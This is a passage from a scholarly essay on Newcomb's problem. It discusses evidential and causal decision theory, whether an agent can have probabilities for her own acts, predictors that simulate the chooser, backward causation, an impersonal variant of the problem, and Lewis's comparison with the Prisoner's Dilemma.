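Beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true. Suppose the chooser starts with a probability of 0.1 for taking one box, because only one player in ten has done so. After thinking it over, she decides on one box and is now almost certain that she will take it, although she has learned nothing new about other players. If being sure that she has decided on one box is enough to make it so, and her decision controls what she does, her new belief provides its own evidence, which outweighs the record of how often other people took one box. Ordinarily,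 such a jump in probability would be wishful thinking. Joyce took the idea from the philosopher David Velleman, who says that people have "epistemic freedom" about their own decisions. Joyce concluded that Newcomb problems are real decisions after all, and that they count against EDT.

Joyce limited the thesis to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and that she thinks depend only on her decision. The second limit matters for Jeffrey's examples. A smoker who has "quit" several times knows that deciding to quit does not ensure that she will, so the thesis gives her little freedom to disregard her history. Taking a box is much easier, and Jeffrey says that a chooser can surely reach out and take one or both as she pleases. So Joyce's reply is strongest in the original problem, where he needs it to be.

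Liu and Price test the thesis with a coin that has a sentence on each face stating that this face has come up. After a toss, the sentence on the upper face is true because that face came up. People can still have good evidence before the toss about which face will come up, for instance if they know the coin is biased, and nothing entitles them to ignore that evidence. So the fact that a belief will justify itself once someone has it does not show that she may disregard earlier evidence against it.

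Their own explanation draws on the philosopher Richard Moran. A person who wonders what she will do now normally answers by considering what she has most reason to do, much as she finds out whether she believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining. Meanwhile, she isn't using the evidence an observer would use. On this account, Joyce's claim that she "need not" follow the earlier evidence is too weak, because she has stopped treating her choice as something to predict.

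Even if Joyce's thesis is right, it concerns only the probability of the act. For the problem to remain a Newcomb problem, m₁ and m₂ must also stay fixed while that probability changes. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) distinguishes two ways of updating other beliefs after a change of mind. Free updating keeps the probabilities of states given acts constant. Constrained updating keeps the probabilities of acts given states constant and adjusts the probabilities of the states to fit.

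Joyce introduces the distinction for a case in which a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot at a king and also makes them miss. Free updating leads the agent to a probability of 0.6 for shooting, and constrained updating to 0.4. Applied to a chooser who begins evenly undecided with R = 0.9, the two methods give:

| Her probability of taking one box | P(million), free | d, free | P(million), constrained | d, constrained |
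|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.55 |
| 0.89 | 0.812 | 0.80 | 0.988 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0 |

The knowledge condition holds throughout under free updating. Under constrained updating, it fails as soon as she leans toward either choice, and she can never become more than 90 per cent sure that she will take one box. Jeffrey's smoker is in the same position.

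Joyce thinks free updating suits people who believe their will is independent of earlier causes, while constrained updating suits those who think a choice can be free even though earlier causes influence it. He leans towards the constrained method for the lesion case but says he has no principled argument against the free one. If he preferred it for the boxes too, his chooser would no longer face a Newcomb problem as she approached a decision, which is close to what Jeffrey believed. However, the description of the problem favours the free method, because it specifies how often the predictor is right about people who make each choice but not how often people choose one box when the million is there.

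A stronger reading of the thesis would also remove the problem. Joyce cites, with broad approval, Price's view that an agent treats her free acts as "probabilistically independent of everything except their effects". Taken literally, this means her choice is no evidence about what is in the box, just as if she were intervening, so d is zero. Joyce needs a weaker claim, that the chooser may disregard her evidence about which act she will perform but must still accept what each act would indicate about the prediction.

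### Can she assign probabilities to her own acts?

All these calculations give the chooser a probability that she will take one box. Some philosophers deny that she can rationally have such a probability while she is still deliberating, a view known by Isaac Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, says that Wolfgang Spohn and Teddy Seidenfeld pushed him to conclude that decision theory should disallow such probabilities. Spohn had written in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under their own control. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that he does not find it absurd.

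In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent who is still choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. If it is right, the breakdown at x = 0 and x = 1 never occurs during deliberation. The strong thesis, which Levi and Spohn defend, is that she gives her options no probabilities at all.

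One of Spohn's arguments for the strong thesis is about betting. People often measure someone's probability for an event by the price she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose a follower of CDT, who thinks two-boxing is better by $1,000, can buy a bet that pays her if she takes one box. If the bet costs $100 and pays $2,100, she will buy it and take one box, since she gains $2,000 from the bet and gives up $1,000. She will do the same if the bet costs $18,000 and pays $20,000, because her net gain is the same. Measured by the prices she accepts, her probability of taking one box would be at least about 0.05 in the first case and at least 0.9 in the second. But she considers only the net gain, so we can't infer from her willingness to bet how likely she thought she was to take one box.

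Hájek and Rabinowicz both reply that this is a problem with measuring probabilities by bets. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if falling asleep would win him a million dollars, because he would lie awake worrying. The bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Joyce similarly says that probabilities for one's own acts are hard to measure but coherent.

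Levi also argues that such probabilities would make the rules of rational choice useless. A rational agent who assigned them would have to be certain that she will choose rationally. She would then regard only the rational options as possible, and the rules could not exclude any of those. Hájek answers that a rational person can doubt her own rationality, and that even someone who is sure she will choose rationally may not yet have worked out which option is rational. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a chooser can be determined to do the rational thing and still be unsure whether that means taking one box or two.

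Spohn also argues that an agent chooses by comparing what would follow from each act, so the probability of the act itself has no role. Under either rule, that probability does have no role in the comparison between one box and two. But Skyrms's models of deliberation consist largely of changes in these probabilities, and Hájek adds that the main purpose of probabilities is to express uncertainty, which a person who is still choosing has. He also finds it odd that someone could have a probability today for what she will choose next Tuesday, lose it when she starts to deliberate, and get it back when she finishes. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, side with Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek.

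The dispute may be partly verbal. Liu and Price trace the opposing view to Frank Ramsey, who defined a person's degrees of belief by the bets she would accept and treated what she is about to do as something she makes true, not something she tries to discover. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief, while Ramsey does not, but both agree that she isn't predicting her choice as an observer would. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the view he attacks as the claim that it is irrational, while deciding, to take account of evidence about what one is likely to do. A chooser could accept this claim and still satisfy the knowledge condition, which requires no evidence about which box she will take.

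If the strong thesis is correct, the knowledge condition needs a different definition of conditional probability. The ordinary definition divides P(correct and one box | B) by P(one box | B), and neither probability would exist. But Ramsey, Hájek and others hold that a person can have a probability for one thing given another without having a probability for the second. Rabinowicz proposes that a set of beliefs with such gaps is acceptable if one could fill them consistently. The knowledge condition passes this test, because any value of P(one box | B) between 0 and 1 is compatible with a probability of R for a correct prediction given each choice. EDT can therefore assign the options the same values as before, and the two rules still disagree.

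She would, however, lose her probability for the million. Rearranging the formula for it gives

x = (P(million | B) − (1 − R)) / (2R − 1)

If R = 0.9 and she gives the million a probability of 0.74, then she must give taking one box a probability of 0.8. Someone who can have no probability for her own act can therefore have no exact probability for what is in the box, only a range from 0.1 to 0.9. Hájek regards this as a serious drawback of the view, because it affects her beliefs about many things she is not deliberating about. Rabinowicz points out another consequence, which bears on Jeffrey's complaint. The probabilities of states given acts and of acts given states together determine the probabilities of the acts, so a chooser who has no probabilities for her acts cannot have both sets of conditional probabilities, and could never be in the overinformed position that Jeffrey describes.

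Neal's derivations for group statistics would also need some adjustment, because they divide by the chooser's own probability of taking one box, which she works out from the rates in the groups. Rabinowicz mentions a version of the strong thesis that would allow this calculation, on which a person can predict her choice when she considers herself as an observer would, but cannot use the prediction while she deliberates. She could work out how likely the predictor is to be right about someone with her background who takes one box, and about someone with her background who takes both, and then deliberate using only those two figures.

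## A predictor that simulates the chooser, or is affected by the later choice

A chooser who learns that the predictor used group statistics may find that her own choice is no evidence of what the opaque box contains. She can still be sure that the predictor set up the boxes before she began to deliberate, and that nothing she does now will change them. But if the predictor runs a conscious simulation of her, she might be the simulation, and her decision would then determine what goes into the box. And if later events can influence earlier ones, her choice might affect what the predictor did the day before. In both cases she can't be sure that the box's contents are causally independent of her choice, so CDT may recommend taking one box.

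### Why near-perfect accuracy may need a simulation

Neal expects that a predictor could do better by using more facts about each person than by sorting people into a few broad groups. But if the facts are detailed enough, perhaps down to the strength of individual connections between brain cells, nobody in the earlier data will resemble the chooser. The predictor then has to know how a brain turns such details into a decision. He thinks an accuracy of about 0.9999 requires simulating her thoughts in detail, along with the room she will sit in, because some people's choices depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation.

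Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A chooser can base her choice on anything she likes, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so a reliable predictor must be able to work out almost anything about her. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", and thinks the predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of her.

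Both arguments depend on how many people choose in such unpredictable ways. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.9999 could do no better than chance on up to one chooser in 5,000. If everyone else had fixed habits, it could reach that accuracy without simulating anybody. But choosers have plenty of time to think, and it seems very likely that more than one in 5,000 would be hard to predict from habits alone.

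In Neal's scenario the predictor measures the chooser's brain and body in the examination room, runs the simulation faster than real life, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty before she goes in to deliberate. Present technology is far from able to do this. Classical physics would allow it in principle, but in quantum physics the no-cloning theorem rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing the original. Nobody knows whether a less exact copy would be enough, because nobody knows how much fine physical detail matters to thought. Neal guesses that a simulation could be conscious and very similar to the chooser, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently. He notes that a program on an ordinary digital computer, unlike a human, could be copied exactly and run in advance in an identical artificial environment.

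### Four possible situations

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. A detailed simulation of the chooser would then be conscious and have thoughts just like hers. If she knows that the predictor works this way, she can't tell while deliberating whether she is the person or the simulation. Lewis called simulation the "potentially predictive process par excellence" in 1979, and Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed it without noticing this consequence.

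If she is the person, her decision determines which boxes the person takes. If she is the simulation, it determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box. The table gives the person's winnings in each case:

| She is | The other one chooses | Winnings if she takes one | Winnings if she takes both | Gain from taking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
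| The person | Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| The simulation | One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The simulation | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is no longer dominant, because it is worse in the last two rows. To apply CDT, one needs only the probability that she is the person, since the gain from taking one box doesn't depend on what the other one chooses. If the two possibilities are equally likely,

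U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

CDT therefore recommends one box, at any accuracy.

For EDT, the other one's choice matters as well. Neal assumes that the person and the simulation make the same choice with probability R, whichever of them she is, and that her choice is no evidence about which she is. If she takes one box, the four rows have probabilities R/2, (1 − R)/2, R/2 and (1 − R)/2. If she takes both, the first and second swap, as do the third and fourth. The values are then

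V(one box) = 1,000,000 × R + 1,001,000 × (1 − R)/2

V(both boxes) = 1,000 × R + 1,001,000 × (1 − R)/2

and the difference is 999,000 × R. At R = 0.9999, one box is worth about $999,950 and both boxes about $1,050.

This margin is almost twice the one under CDT. Neal explains that CDT counts only what her decision causes, while EDT also treats the decision as evidence that the other one will choose the same way. At R = 0.5, her choice gives no evidence about the other one's, and both rules favour taking one box by $499,500.

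### Equal odds, and concern for the person

The recommendation doesn't require exactly equal odds. If s is her probability of being the simulation, CDT favours one box whenever s × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × 1,000, that is, whenever s is above 1/1,001.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, also derive the figure of $499,500, and then consider a predictor that is only 75 per cent accurate. It tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the box at random, and after tails, it runs a simulation of the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Only the person deliberates after heads, but both the person and the simulation deliberate after tails. This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether somebody wakes once or twice without remembering the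 other waking, and philosophers disagree about what probability she should give heads when she wakes. On one view, the chooser should give heads a probability of 1/2, so her probability of being the simulation is 1/4. On the other, both probabilities are 1/3. CDT favours taking one box by $249,250 on the first view and by about $332,667 on the second, so the chooser doesn't need to settle the dispute.

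The number of simulations matters more. Neal imagines a predictor that runs three and follows the majority. If the chooser is sure that all the other versions of her will take one box, her own choice can't change the majority, and CDT favours taking both by $250. He finds that the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, though this is worth only eight cents more than always taking one. But the same formula favours two-boxing for someone who is sure that the other versions will take both, since she can't change that majority either. So a follower of CDT who learns that there are three simulations instead of one can no longer be certain that her rule leads to one-boxing.

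All these figures assume that, if she is the simulation, she cares how much the person wins. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the simulated choice, and the simulation will never spend any money. If she cared only about money she would receive herself, she should choose as if she were the person. EDT would then recommend taking one box and CDT would recommend taking both, as usual.

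Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the chooser's thoughts are almost identical to those of the person who opens the box, and she is never sure that she isn't that person. He also doubts that it is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in so narrow a sense would have no reason to care about her own future. This second argument is weaker, because a person will live through her own future, but the simulation will not become the person who opens the box. Still, the chooser needs to care only slightly about the person. With equal odds of being the simulation or the person, CDT recommends one box if she values a dollar for the person at more than a tenth of a cent for herself.

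The assumption fits poorly with Neal's own conditions, under which choosers care only about what they themselves receive. If the simulation counts as someone else, the rules conflict again under a strict reading of those conditions.

### Whether the chooser still faces a Newcomb problem

Neal's conditions also require the chooser to believe the description of the set-up, including that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Someone who thinks she may be the simulation can't be confident of this. Neal accepts that this could be seen as violating the conditions, and he thinks a Newcomb problem with a very accurate predictor is impossible if so. If the scenario is allowed anyway, one-boxing is correct under both rules.

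The first reading seems better. Causal independence fails because she gives a probability of one half to being the one whose decision determines what is in the box. The knowledge condition still holds, since her choice is excellent evidence about the other one's choice. The scenario also fails Bermúdez's test, because EDT and CDT agree. Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal concludes from the agreement between EDT and CDT that this intuition doesn't support EDT over CDT if only a simulation could be that accurate.

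The predictor's accuracy also depends on the chooser being unable to tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Neal mentions a simulation that is good enough to be conscious but flawed enough that it notices inconsistencies in its surroundings. The simulation should then take one box, while the real person, who notices no inconsistencies, should take both. The predictor would fill the box for everybody and be wrong every time.

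Somebody who rejects functionalism might think that a simulation could reproduce her decision without being conscious, as a philosophical zombie would. Since she knows that she is conscious, she knows that she is the person and not the simulation, and that the contents of the box are fixed. Neal would then treat the simulation like prediction from group statistics, where CDT recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one. On this view, a valid Newcomb problem can have an accuracy of 0.9999 after all.

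But she has to be very sure that the predictor didn't run a conscious simulation of her. Suppose she gives a probability of c to its having run one, and thinks that if it did, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. Her probability of being the simulation is then c/2, and CDT recommends one box once c is above about 0.002. Neal sets aside choosers who merely suspect that the predictor uses a simulation, but it is natural to suspect this after seeing an almost perfect record that one can't explain. A chooser who thinks there is a 1% chance that functionalism is true and the predictor used this method would take one box under either rule. So a very good record can make the set-up invalid, by leading the chooser to suspect a method that undermines causal independence.

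Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory, under which the chooser should decide as if she were selecting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is used, including inside the predictor's model of her. She should therefore take one box if the model is accurate, whether or not it is conscious. Neal points out that this advice already follows from CDT if the model is conscious. He is unsure whether any simulation could be too accurate to resemble prediction from groups, yet not accurate enough to be conscious.

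### Nozick's exclusion and Mackie's argument

A simulated chooser affects the box through ordinary causation, since she decides first and the predictor then acts on her decision. Nozick said in 1969 that he would not consider backward causation, in which an effect comes before its cause. Leaving it out is reasonable because, as Leslie (1991) observes, there would be no paradox if the chooser knew that taking one box caused the earlier prediction. She would take one box to get the million.

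Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, doubted that anything remains of the problem once one excludes backward causation. In his version, a "seer" has been right about everyone who has played so far, and the closed box holds $10,000 or nothing. He held that causal dependence matters, not probabilistic dependence, and that the player can't affect what is in the box. One could defend one-boxing by supposing that the player brings about the past, but he called this extravagant. He concluded that no conceivable situation satisfies everything that people naturally take the story to require. If one explains how the seer succeeds, one has to give up some other part of the description, such as the player's freedom to choose or the fixed contents of the box.

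Bermúdez, who shares much of Mackie's scepticism, was not convinced that Mackie had covered every possibility. Mackie seems to have missed prediction from group statistics, which needs no influence on the past and leaves people free to change their minds. But this method makes many mistakes, and Mackie's seer has made none. For a predictor as accurate as the seer, Neal's view is close to Mackie's, because the only method Neal can find puts causal independence in doubt.

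*against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), a blog post, argues for a more general impossibility. It starts from the philosopher Terence Horgan's account of the problem, in which the chooser knows that she will very probably act as predicted, without relying on evidence about which act she will perform. The post argues that nobody could rationally have this knowledge, because the chooser would have to know of a mechanism that links the prediction to her act. If the mechanism works whatever she thinks, she has nothing to decide, and if her thinking can change the act, she can't be sure that the prediction will still match.

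The second half of this dilemma is mistaken. A predictor can allow for the effects of deliberation, as Neal's predictor does by observing what people finally choose. A chooser who doesn't know her group can then rely on the predictor's record no matter how likely she is to take one box, so she needs no evidence about her act. A simulation would allow for deliberation even more directly, because it would carry out the deliberation itself.

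### Schmidt's dwarfs

*Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (Schmidt 1998) tries to refute Mackie with a story set in a universe that obeys deterministic, classical laws. You find two open boxes. One contains a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty, but a note explains that it holds a cheque too small to see, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. Tiny beings called dwarfs have predicted whether you will take the £1,000, and have written the million on the tiny cheque only if you will leave it. Thousands of people have already played, and the dwarfs have been right about all of them.

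The dwarfs are made of particles far smaller than those in human bodies, so they can measure human particles precisely enough to predict human behaviour 24 hours ahead. Affecting anything on a human scale is much harder for them and takes at least 24 hours and one minute. They write the tiny cheque 24 hours before your time to decide runs out, so by the time they could tell you the amount, you have already chosen. No human instrument can detect the cheque. The delay also prevents causal loops, in which someone learns what the dwarfs predicted and then does the opposite.

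Schmidt concludes that the player's choice influences, in at least one reasonable sense, what the dwarfs wrote the day before. Leaving the £1,000 is a means of getting the million, and a means is ordinarily a cause of its end. He also imagines robots that kill a dwarf whenever they predict that the player will take the £1,000. He thinks a court would convict a player who knew this and took the money anyway, and would say that the player had caused the death.

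He acknowledges that nothing physical travels back in time, and that the state of the player's body a day earlier causes both the choice and the prediction. He replies that in a deterministic universe the whole earlier state of the world is a common cause of any two later events, so having a common cause doesn't rule out that one causes the other. But when somebody lights a match, the earlier state of the world leads to the flame through her striking it, whereas in the dwarfs' world it leads to the tiny cheque and to the player's choice by separate routes. Neal finds no backward causation, in the ordinary sense, in the story, and the dwarfs concede that a player who could learn the amount in time would take everything.

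On Neal's assumptions, the player has a better reason to leave the £1,000. The dwarfs' computer predicts a person from the motion of her particles, so it has to work out everything that happens in her brain, which amounts to simulating her thoughts in detail. If that simulation is conscious, the player may herself be the simulation whose decision the dwarfs are about to read. Her choice could then affect the prediction without influencing the past, so CDT recommends leaving the money.

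The story shows that a perfect predictor is conceivable in a classical universe, though Schmidt hadn't finished proving that the dwarfs are physically possible even there. The one-minute limit, which Neal criticises, isn't essential. The dwarfs could write the cheque 23 hours before the player finishes reading the note and give her an hour to think, and their message would still arrive too late.

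### One-boxing as a cause

Price and Liu reach a similar conclusion from a theory of causation, without appealing to physics. As Gallow explains, they hold an agency theory, on which C causes E if it would be rational for someone who wanted only E to bring about C. This reverses the usual order of explanation, so that aspirin causes headaches to go away because taking it is a sensible way to get rid of one. If taking one box is an effective way to get the million, it counts as a cause of the earlier prediction. CDT must then use the same probabilities as EDT. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, both rules value one box at $990,000 and both boxes at $11,000.

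Joyce's definition rules out backward causation, so it excludes this case. He wants to test CDT against its rivals, and a case in which they all agree can't do that. Price and Liu want to know whether Newcomb's problem is an example of backward causation, so they can't accept a definition that settles the question in advance.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, expects critics to call such a proposal a verbal trick, on the grounds that a new label can't make an irrational act rational. He defends it by comparing causation with chance. Lewis held that a person's confidence in an event should normally match what she believes its chance to be, but he made an exception for evidence such as a reliable crystal ball. Someone who sees in the ball that a fair coin will land heads should bet on heads. Ned Hall suggested dropping the exception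 and saying that where crystal balls work, the chances themselves are strange. Price suggests that where near-perfect predictors exist, causation is strange in the same way. He also argues that Lewis's advice about crystal balls amounts to following EDT in some decisions, although Lewis rejected EDT.

The dispute is partly about the word "cause". Price, Liu and Joyce could agree about when the predictor filled the box, how often it is right, and what a friend looking into the box would see, and still disagree about whether to call the choice a cause. A test for valid set-ups could avoid the word by requiring that the predictor has finished before the chooser starts to deliberate, and that no signal or physical process runs from her deliberations to the box. Price and Liu's case would meet this requirement.

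The two-boxer's premise that the choice can't affect the contents remains in dispute. On the agency theory, nobody can know this without first knowing whether one-boxing is a rational way to get the million, so a two-boxer who relies on it assumes what he set out to prove. But for the same reason, Price and Liu can't argue that one-boxing is rational because it causes the prediction. They need another argument, and the predictor's record is the obvious basis for one.

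Price would take one box in the most "supernatural" versions, but in more realistic ones he thinks followers of EDT should take both, as followers of CDT do. So on his view, whether a choice counts as a cause of the prediction depends on how the predictor works.

### A decision that comes before the prediction

Spohn, too, defends one-boxing on causal grounds, but without letting any cause come after its effect. He separates the decision from the act of taking a box, and places the decision before the prediction:

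```
Usual account:     contents ← prediction ← state of mind → decision → act

Spohn's account:   contents ← prediction ← decision → act
```

In the lower line the decision causes both the prediction and the act. A follower of CDT who evaluates the decision, not just the act, should therefore decide to take one box. Cooper and colleagues group Spohn's account with others that put the agent causally upstream of the prediction. They contrast these accounts with the simulation argument, in which a chooser who may be a simulation influences either the prediction or the person's act, but never both.

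The account fits someone who made up her mind years ago and just carries out her plan at the boxes. It is harder to apply to someone who first hears of the problem after the predictor has finished because, as Neal objected, people can change their minds while they deliberate.

For example, suppose 1,000 people arrive, half inclined towards one box and half towards both, and the predictor detects every inclination. In the deliberation room, 50 people on each side change their minds. The predictor is then right about 450 of the 500 who take one box and 450 of the 500 who take both, so R = 0.9. The 100 people who changed their minds acted on a decision they made after the prediction, and that decision had no effect on it. Spohn could answer that the predictor misread them and their real view was the one they ended with. But then that view didn't cause the prediction either, so his argument for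 one-boxing doesn't apply to them.

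## One prediction for everybody, and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A choice can be evidence about what is in the box even if the predictor has never examined the chooser. Neal shows this with a simpler game he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor estimates q, the share of some population that would take one box. It puts the million in every chooser's opaque box if q is above one half, and leaves every opaque box empty if q is below one half.

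The choosers know this rule and a number R, between 0.5 and 1. They know that q is either R or 1 − R, but not which. If R is 0.8, a chooser knows that four people in five make the same choice, but not which choice it is. She might believe this because a friend she trusts has examined the evidence about q and told her so.

### What a typical chooser should believe

Suppose that the chooser begins by thinking the two values of q equally likely, and that she sees herself as typical of the population. Being typical means that if a share q of the population would take one box, her own probability of taking one box is also q. If she takes one box, the prediction is correct exactly when q = R, so Bayes' rule gives

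P(correct | one box and B)
= P(q = R | one box and B)
= 0.5 × R / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R))
= R

If she takes both, the prediction is correct exactly when q = 1 − R. In that case a share R of the population takes both boxes, so

P(correct | both boxes and B)
= P(q = 1 − R | both boxes and B)
= 0.5 × R / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R))
= R

The knowledge condition therefore holds. At R = 0.8, d is 0.6, and the expected value under EDT is $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. CDT recommends taking both, as usual.

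The predictor's results among actual choosers look quite different. With 1,000 choosers and R = 0.8, there are two possibilities:

| | One-boxers | Each receives | Two-boxers | Each receives | Predictor is right about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8 | 800 | $1,000,000 | 200 | $1,001,000 | Every one-boxer, no two-boxer |
| q = 0.2 | 200 | $0 | 800 | $1,000 | Every two-boxer, no one-boxer |

In the standard problem, an observer who has seen the predictor's record finds the same accuracy for both choices. Here the accuracy is 100 per cent for one choice and zero for the other, so that condition fails. An observer who knows the record also knows what is in every box, and d is zero for him.

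In the standard problem, the chooser estimates R from the predictor's record. In the impersonal problem, she works R out from her uncertainty about q and her belief that she is typical. Knowing the record would spoil this problem, because if she heard what even one earlier chooser had found in the opaque box, she would know what was in her own.

### Learning about the majority

She can learn enough from other people's choices without hearing about the money. With R = 0.8, each one-boxer she sees multiplies the odds that one-boxers are the majority by four, and each two-boxer divides them by four. If she sees ten people choose and eight of them take one box, those odds are 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1. Her probability for the million is then 0.99994 if she takes one box and 0.99902 if she takes both. The difference, about 0.0009, is just too small for EDT to recommend leaving the $1,000, so EDT and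 CDT now both recommend taking both boxes.

If the chooser thinks she is untypical, that also makes d smaller, as it did for the former intelligence officer. A predictor that uses several groups can keep the chooser from knowing which one she is in, but here there is only one group and everybody who plays belongs to it. Neal admits that this might make the knowledge condition hard to satisfy in practice. He suggests leaving out unusual people, not revealing exactly which population the predictor sampled, and avoiding groups such as a class of students who all know each other. Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week would be a better group, since hardly anyone has an opinion about how they choose.

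A typical chooser's own choice can give her evidence about what thousands of strangers will choose. Neal's example is the adults of Toronto. The climate there may affect how people think, Torontonians from old local families may share genes that matter to reasoning, and many others may have read the same book from the same shop. Influences like these could lead the chooser and the people in the predictor's sample to choose alike, and she doesn't know which of them are at work or which way they push. If she discovered that something peculiar to her dominated her choice, the correlation would disappear.

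The predictor sets up the game by searching for a value of q that remains true once people hear the corresponding R. Like the standard predictor, it uses faked evidence in the search. For example, if it announces an R of 0.64 and 36 per cent of a sample then take one box, it can leave every opaque box empty and run the game truthfully. Neal points out that a suitable value must exist in the impersonal game if the share of one-boxers varies continuously with the announced R and isn't exactly one half when people hear that R is 0.5, whereas the standard predictor's search could fail.

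### Who ends up richer

One-boxers in the standard problem can ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, but they can't ask this in the impersonal problem, because either everybody's opaque box holds the million or nobody's does. In both rows of the table, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

Before the boxes are open, however, the one-boxers expect to find the million and the two-boxers don't. Neal explains that each chooser takes her own act as a sign of what most people do. Only those in the majority are right about the million, whichever choice they made. So EDT can recommend one-boxing in a game where the one-boxers are certain to do worse than the two-boxers. A follower of EDT can reply that the chooser doesn't know which row she is in, and that her act is evidence about it. But the follower can't point to any actual group of one-boxers who did better than the two-boxers in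 the same game.

### Lewis's argument about the two prisoners

In the usual story of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will serve longer if both confess than if neither does. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, replaced the prison sentences with money. Each prisoner may take $1,000 from a transparent box. If she declines it, her partner receives a million dollars. Each prisoner's winnings then match those of Newcomb's chooser, with the partner's decision in place of the prediction.

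In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem, the player can take or leave a thousand dollars, and nothing she does can affect whether she gets the million. The problems seem to differ in what the million depends on. In the dilemma, she gets it if and only if her partner declines the thousand, while in Newcomb's problem she gets it if and only if the predictor predicted that she would decline.

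Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, since its timing matters only for making it causally independent of the choice. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could be used to predict the choice. One such process is putting a replica of the player in the same situation and seeing what it does. The replica can be a poor one, and the easiest to find is another person facing the same choice. The partner is such a person, so the dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner.

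EDT can recommend declining the thousand even if the partner isn't a good replica of the player. Lewis averages the player's probability that the two will act alike if she takes the thousand with her probability that they will if she declines it. EDT recommends declining when this average is above 0.5005, which is equivalent to d > 0.001. Lewis would take the thousand however alike the partners were. He called Prisoner's Dilemmas "the most down-to-earth versions of Newcomb's Problem now available", and thought that critics who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to matter had overlooked how common these dilemmas are.

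Lewis noted that some pairs fall short of the threshold, because the partners are too different, or both likely to choose at random, or because the sure prize is too large compared with the other one. EDT and CDT then agree. He was still willing to call this a version of Newcomb's problem, since the causal structure is the same, but it doesn't qualify if EDT and CDT must recommend different choices in a valid Newcomb problem. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel also holds that only some dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems.

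A player's expectation that she and her partner will act alike is not enough for EDT to recommend declining the thousand. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that she will decline it and, for unrelated reasons, 99 per cent sure that her partner will. She should then be about 98 per cent sure that they will act alike. But her choice is no evidence about her partner's, so d is zero and EDT recommends taking the thousand.

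Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. If a player has watched a computer replica copy her every movement, she can make it certain that the replica will decline if she declines herself, although she doesn't cause it to. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation" and thinks it as good a reason for acting as causation. He extends the argument to imperfect replicas, saying it doesn't matter to the player whether a computer goes wrong 8 per cent of the time because of random voltage changes or because its model of her is crude. But the source of the errors could matter to the knowledge condition, because voltage changes are equally likely to spoil any prediction, while a crude model might fail on occasions she can recognise, such as when an unusual argument has just occurred to her.

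### Bermúdez's objection

Bermúdez denies that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. He argues that the dilemma is by definition a strategic problem, in which neither player knows anything about the other's choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice and the prediction are correlated. Neal replies that this is only a dispute about terminology, which doesn't settle what two people with these payoffs should do or whether EDT and CDT would imply different choices for them.

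In 2013 Bermúdez had offered an argument that depended less on wording. If the players are confident that they are replicas of each other, they can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they act differently, and without those outcomes they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This would be a good objection if the comparison required near-certainty, but it doesn't. Suppose an undecided player thinks there is a 0.6 probability that her partner will act as she does, whichever way she chooses. She gives a probability of 0.3 to each of the two outcomes in which they act alike, and 0.2 to each of the others. All four are serious possibilities, and d is 0.2, far more than EDT needs to recommend declining. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also judges Bermúdez's argument unsound and sides with Lewis.

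### A shared way of deliberating

Another objection borrows from the tickle defence. If what the players have in common affects their choices by inclining them to take the thousand, a player who notices this inclination in herself learns nothing more about her partner from her decision.

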